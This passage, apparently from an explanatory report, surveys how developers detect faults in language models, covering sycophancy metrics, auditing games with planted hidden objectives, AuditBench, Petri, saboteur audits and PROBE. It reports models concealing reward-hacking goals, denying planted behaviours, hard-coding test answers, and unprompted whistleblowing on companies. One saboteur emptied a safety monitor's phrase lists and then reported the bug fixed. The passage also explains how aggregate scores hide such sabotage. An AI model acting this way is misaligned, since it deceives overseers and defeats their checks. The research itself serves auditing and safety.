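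Much of that modest success may not come from the user's words. A small trained network scored 33.1 percent when it read the user's message and 32.0 percent when it read only the ChatGPT reply that came before. Changes in how a user wrote were more informative for some methods. One such change came from a user who asked for Instagram profile text for a watch shop and then wrote only "SHORTER". One anomaly detector improved from 20.0 to 32.8 percent when it also had the user's previous message. Sheahan's judges read whole conversations, so they may do better than detectors that read one or two messages.

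*MonitrLLM* (2026) collected conversations along with users' own ratings and notes. Users were less satisfied with conversations that contained a failure, rating them 3.02 on average, compared with 4.54 for the others. But most of the failures were recognizable only with the user's note. In 11 of the 45 conversations with failures, neither the note nor the conversation was enough to identify what had gone wrong.

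### When a fault pleases people

A user who enjoys being flattered shows no dissatisfaction. In March 2025, a month before the HH release, OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries treat these emails as one of the first signs that something was wrong. A search for conversations in which users' moods worsened would probably have missed the ones these people had with ChatGPT.

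*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on a larger scale, from more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A classifier identified conversations that might distort users' beliefs, lead them to hand over moral judgments, or lead them to hand over personal decisions. All three kinds had a higher thumbs-up rate than conversations overall.

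The ratings differed when the conversation contained signs that harm had already happened. Users who had sent messages written by Claude, and often regretted it, gave fewer thumbs-up than average, while users who had adopted false beliefs gave more. Users with false beliefs didn't know anything was wrong, so their mood might never worsen during the conversation. This pattern is what one would expect if ratings reflect only harm that people recognize, though the people who click these buttons are not typical of all users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a better answer.

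A model trained on such ratings may not pick up all of their bias. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a network that learns to predict which answers people prefer and supplies a reward during training. On 360 artificial prompts designed to invite this kind of harm, choosing the answers it scored highest did not make harmful answers much more or less common. The preference model was therefore less biased than the raw thumbs ratings, but it gave little protection against harmful answers.

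Judging models by users' reactions could even make a more accurate model look worse. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and challenged its answers to factual questions. It was accurate 81.9 percent of the time when told to put accuracy before agreement, 59.6 percent with no special instructions and 8.7 percent when told to be highly sycophantic. About 400 people then used these versions, or a mildly sycophantic one, to discuss policy questions or get feedback on emails. They rated the most accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others.

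But the sycophantic versions did not get significantly higher ratings than the one with no special instructions. People in this study seem to have disliked being contradicted more than they liked extra flattery. The accurate version was also instructed to point out problems in users' reasoning, so its manner may have lowered its ratings as much as its accuracy did.

The HH update came to light because some users object to flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of user discussions, found people who welcomed ChatGPT's validation and others who complained that they could no longer trust its evaluations. An average can hide the second group. If 90 percent of users rate an update 0.1 points higher than the old version and 10 percent rate it 0.5 points lower, the average still rises by 0.04. Sheahan's judges read individual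 conversations, so they might find the unhappy 10 percent when an A/B test would not.

A more direct approach is to look for flattery itself, however the user reacts. Anthropic did this with an automatic classifier that checked whether Claude pushed back, kept its position when challenged, and gave praise in proportion to merit. In a passage quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, Anthropic reports sycophancy in 9 percent of conversations where people sought personal guidance. The rate was 25 percent in those about relationships and 38 percent in those about spirituality. These rates depend on the classifier's accuracy. The approach also requires knowing what to look for, which was no obstacle for OpenAI. Its staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o before the HH update, and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

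## Blind searches for a flaw planted in a language model

Nobody knows how many other habits like the goblins ChatGPT has, so nobody can say what share of them OpenAI's searches find. Measuring that share, called recall, requires knowing the faults in advance. Researchers therefore train a fault into a model on purpose, then ask people or programs who don't know what it is to look for it. If these auditors find the planted fault in 12 of 20 models, their recall is 60 percent. Polynomaly's labeled policies made a similar measurement possible for anomaly detectors.

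### Four teams and a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an early test of this kind, which it calls an auditing game. Anthropic trained a language model to seek high scores by exploiting faults in a reward model, a network that grades answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes teams finding it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into features that people can often name.

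Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate between about 20 and 99 percent. The same people can't repeat the search, because they now know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore replaced them with a language-model agent that could begin each search without knowing the answer. The agent could question the model, search its training data by meaning, and examine its internals.

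A single agent found the objective in 13 percent of runs, and it often failed because it fixated on an early idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent. At the single-agent rate, at least one of four independent attempts would succeed about 43 percent of the time. Searching the training data and examining the model's internals were both key to winning. These figures may be optimistic, since Anthropic also used this game to develop the agent.

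Outsiders usually can't search a commercial model's training data or examine its internals. In a separate auditing game that Sheshadri and colleagues mention, access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

### Fifty-six models that deny their faults

One hidden objective can't show which tools work in general. AuditBench has 14 planted behaviors, including flattering users, inventing citations, and secretly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues built and tested the models as follows:

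1. They trained each behavior into the model Llama 3.3 70B in two ways. One used 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other used 40,000 invented documents that described a model behaving that way.
2. They provoked the models into admitting the behavior and had another model rewrite the admissions to remove them. Some models then trained to imitate the rewritten replies. Others trained with a method called KTO, which also penalizes the original admissions. With two ways to plant each behavior and two ways to hide it, this made 56 models.
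3. An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each one and made up to ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess matched the planted behavior. The team repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

Sheshadri and colleagues report that using KTO in the second step made models admit their behavior less often. The rate fell from about 9 percent of test prompts to about 1 percent for models trained on conversations, and from about 51 percent to about 2 percent for those trained on documents.

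The table shows the agent's success rate with some of the tools. It could always hold ordinary conversations with the model.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue varied pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Have the model write the user's next message in varied settings | 53.2% |
| Dictate the first words of the model's replies to varied prompts | 51.6% |
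| Read summaries of conversations by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Adjust the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

With the three best tools, a second language model wrote the varied inputs. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, the same three techniques scored between 34.5 and 35.0 percent, no better than ordinary conversation.

One planted behavior shows why these techniques can help. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else, so an agent that never claimed to work at Anthropic would see nothing odd. But when the model had to write the user's messages, it wrote them as people who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this clue and identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

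The best tool, which has a model continue raw text, worked mostly on models trained on documents. It succeeded on 86.6 percent of runs with those that had learned by imitation to hide, and on 82.6 percent with those trained by KTO. Since its overall average was 58.0 percent, its success rate on models trained on conversations must have been only about 31 percent. The tool asks a model for a document, which is the form in which the document-trained models learned about their behavior. On the hardest group, trained on conversations and then KTO, 9 of 12 tools did worse than no tool. The results also appear to include 12 models on which the team had tuned its tools.

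An auditor also can't fairly be blamed for missing a flaw that rarely appears. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 smaller AuditBench models, based on Qwen3-14B. Only seven showed their behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and at a rate more than 20 percentage points above the original model's. Sheshadri and colleagues applied a weaker test to the larger models and found that all 56 showed their behaviors more than the original Llama did.

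### Evidence that the agent didn't use

Several tools produced good clues that didn't help the agent, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They first checked whether a tool's output contained enough information to identify the behavior, then whether an agent with the tool did identify it.

In two-thirds of the runs where agents had a tool for making the model continue raw text, they never used it. In other runs, agents misread the evidence. One model became drastically more peppy as a conversation went on, and agents mistook this for sycophancy even though the Petri summaries explicitly described its rising enthusiasm. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and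 code.

Tools can also distract agents. Models adjusted to be more honest often admitted to faults they didn't have, and agents wasted effort investigating those faults. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents without them. Half of these agents asked about ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which none of the 14 behaviors involved. The summaries helped with the model that deferred to users even when they were wrong, which agents identified in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without Petri. For a model that withheld information to protect animals, successes fell from 60 without Petri to 37 with it. More capable agents might use the same clues better, so the gap could be smaller with current models.

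### Petri's invented situations

Researchers more often use Petri as an auditor on its own. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which describes a situation to test in a few sentences. Anthropic explains that an auditor model then invents the details, plays the users, and makes up the results of any tools the target model calls. The auditor can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model scores the finished transcripts for faults such as deception and sycophancy, so people can read the worst ones first.

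In Petri's first large test, in October 2025, Anthropic ran it on 14 models with 111 seed instructions. Some models, acting as agents inside invented companies, tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders. When Anthropic changed the scenario one element at a time, some models still tried to report the company even when its supposed offense was dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. This suggests that their behavior depended more on a familiar kind of story than on the harm involved.

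Petri's scores don't estimate how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) explains that they depend on how many seed instructions could provoke a given fault, and that number is largely arbitrary. If Anthropic doubled the number of seed instructions that could provoke lying, the deception score would probably rise without any change in the model. Comparing two models on the same seed instructions avoids this problem.

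Many models also recognize that Petri is testing them. Anthropic rewrote the instructions to be more realistic and added a classifier that makes the auditor revise implausible messages before the target sees them. Together, these changes produced a median drop of 47.3 percent in how often Claude models mentioned being tested. A model with that drop would go from mentioning it in 40 percent of conversations to about 21 percent. Models may also recognize a test without mentioning it.

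To make the tests more realistic, the new instructions made opportunities for misbehavior less obvious by placing them later and surrounding them with routine material, but some models missed them. Several models took fewer unprompted drastic actions, but this may have been only because they noticed fewer chances to act. Anthropic later handed Petri to the nonprofit Meridian Labs and released an add-on that runs tests with a model's real instructions and surrounding software.

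### Three saboteurs among five models

AuditBench contains no clean models, so it can't test whether an auditor would raise a false alarm about one. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included two models without a planted flaw alongside three they had trained to sabotage work at Anthropic. Petri, run with the settings Anthropic uses before releasing a model, produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions. Bowman, who does this job in real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

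Bowman classified all five correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97 percent for the three saboteurs and below 50 percent for the other two. Random guessing would get all five right once in 32 attempts, but he also found clear examples of sabotage by each saboteur. One, asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, emptied the lists of suspicious phrases that the monitor searched for and reported the problem as fixed. Someone who checked only whether the crashes had stopped might have missed the sabotage.

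Petri's own summary report and average scores exposed only one of the three. Its judge had almost always flagged sabotage in the individual transcripts, but this evidence disappeared when Petri combined thousands of them. If a typical transcript scores 3 out of 10 for misbehavior and 20 of 2,100 score 10 for blatant sabotage, those 20 raise the average only from 3.00 to 3.07. Bowman found most of the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts himself.

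The two clean models made the averages harder to interpret, because they misbehaved more than the Claude models Anthropic had released. All three saboteurs would have stood out against a released model. In other ways the test was easy, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide from an audit, and they also sabotaged some work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave Petri more chances to catch them. Treutlein and colleagues expect a model that does only slightly worse work than it could to be much harder to catch, since each transcript might look like an honest mistake.

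### Paying an auditor by the violation

Petri's auditor follows instructions but doesn't learn from its successes. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train an auditor against a fixed target, much as the Go adversary was trained against KataGo. The target was an agent that books flights and must obey 20 rules, such as quoting prices only in US dollars and asking for confirmation before changing a booking. The auditor played a customer and saw only the agent's replies. A separate program checked the full log, including hidden tool calls, against every rule.

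It is much easier to catch the agent breaking some rules than others. It can fail to mention premium seats or to suggest a round trip in almost every reply, but it can exceed the passenger limit only if it makes a booking. Suppose all rules are equally serious and the auditor earns one point per violation. Triggering the same omission in eight replies earns 8 points, while finding three different violations earns 3. Training would favor the eight repeats, although the developer would learn about only one problem from them.

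PROBE gives full credit for the first violation of a rule in a conversation, half for the second, and none after that. The eight repeats now earn 1.5 points and the three different violations still earn 3. Because this count restarts with each conversation, PROBE also adds a bonus for violations that have been rare so far. Other terms reward the auditor for reaching new stages of a booking and for writing like a real customer.

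Mishra and colleagues trained auditors with several methods, including GRPO and DPO. GRPO learns from how much better one attempt scored than others, while DPO learns only from which attempt scored best and which scored worst. The table shows the results of 50 test conversations with each auditor.

| Auditor | Rules found broken | Violations per 100 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Random travel requests | 1 of 20 | 28 |
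| Untrained model with 30 billion parameters | 7 of 20 | 620 |
| Trained 4-billion model, less credit for repeats (GRPO) | 11 of 20 | 1,914 |
| Trained 4-billion model, full PROBE reward (GRPO) | 12 of 20 | 1,176 |
| Trained 4-billion model, full PROBE reward (DPO) | 12 of 20 | 836 |

The auditor that found 1,914 violations exposed fewer broken rules than the one that found 836. The auditor with more violations kept repeating them even though it received no credit after the second violation of a rule in a conversation. With a third training method, rewarding any violation produced the most violations of all but exposed only 7 broken rules, compared with 9 when the auditor earned credit for each rule separately.

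The auditors also learned to exploit their reward by producing conversations that an LLM judge wrongly flagged as violations. The judge decided whether four of the rules had been broken, and it agreed with human labels in only 39.6 percent of 208 cases. During GRPO training, the number of missing confirmations it flagged rose from 133 to 302, but an exact check confirmed none of them.

When Mishra and colleagues replaced the judge with exact checks, the best trained auditors had found 11 broken rules and the untrained one had still found 7. But an untrained 30-billion-parameter model that simply played a cooperative customer found 12, because it completed more bookings. In the GRPO test, 461 of the agent's 470 tool calls were searches and three were bookings, which meant many rules never applied. Training helped less on the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, where it raised the number of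 broken rules found from 2 to 3 out of 10.

Nobody planted these violations, so 11 out of 20 is not a measure of recall. The agent might obey some of the other nine rules no matter how hard an auditor tried to make it break them. PROBE's score is useful for comparing auditors, but it doesn't show how many violations the best one missed.

### Are planted flaws like natural ones?

The main objection to planted flaws is that the training used to create them may make them unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) supports this objection with evidence from 33 models. It compares a model's activations on the first few words of random web pages before and after the training. Even on these unrelated texts, the average difference pointed to the subject of the training. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the difference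 translated into words such as "culinary". An agent given these clues was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject of the training as agents that could only chat with the model, and over 30 times better at identifying the details.

The trace probably appeared because all the training examples shared a subject. Mixing in unrelated text mostly removed it. A natural flaw, which a model picks up among millions of unrelated examples, may leave no such trace.

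Szablewski and colleagues trained three harmless habits, such as favoring Italian food, into small models by seven methods, and adjusted the training so that each habit appeared about equally often under every method. They then tried to identify the habits with activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. The oracles succeeded 41.1 percent of the time on average. They succeeded about 11 percent of the time when the team built the habit into one of the model's original training stages, which is closer to how a natural flaw might arise, and 16.3 percent of the time when the model had learned the habit only by imitating another model's answers.

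This suggests that tests on planted flaws often overstate how well tools that read a model's internals would work on natural flaws. But realism doesn't have a consistent effect. Mixing in unrelated data made a habit harder for the oracles to identify in two of eight comparisons, easier in two, and made little difference in four.

*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reports a similar inconsistency in 163 models with planted medical biases. Among models that chose lower doses for Asian patients, those that had kept more of their medical knowledge revealed more about the bias. Among models that favored a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis in women, those that had kept more of their conversational ability revealed less. The auditing agent did best when a model's written reasoning mentioned the bias.

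Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to deny what they did, but no one has reported that GPT-5.1 was trained to conceal its use of the browser as a calculator. An automated Anthropic auditor that found 7 of 10 planted behaviors also found an unknown share of the natural flaws in Claude 4, including a tendency to drift into what Anthropic calls "spiritual bliss".

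A more direct test would give auditors an old model with a well-documented natural fault without telling them what the fault was. OpenAI came close to this when its audit of GPT-5.1 detected calculator hacking, but the team already knew about the fault. A newer language model acting as the auditor might also know about it if its training data included the published reports.
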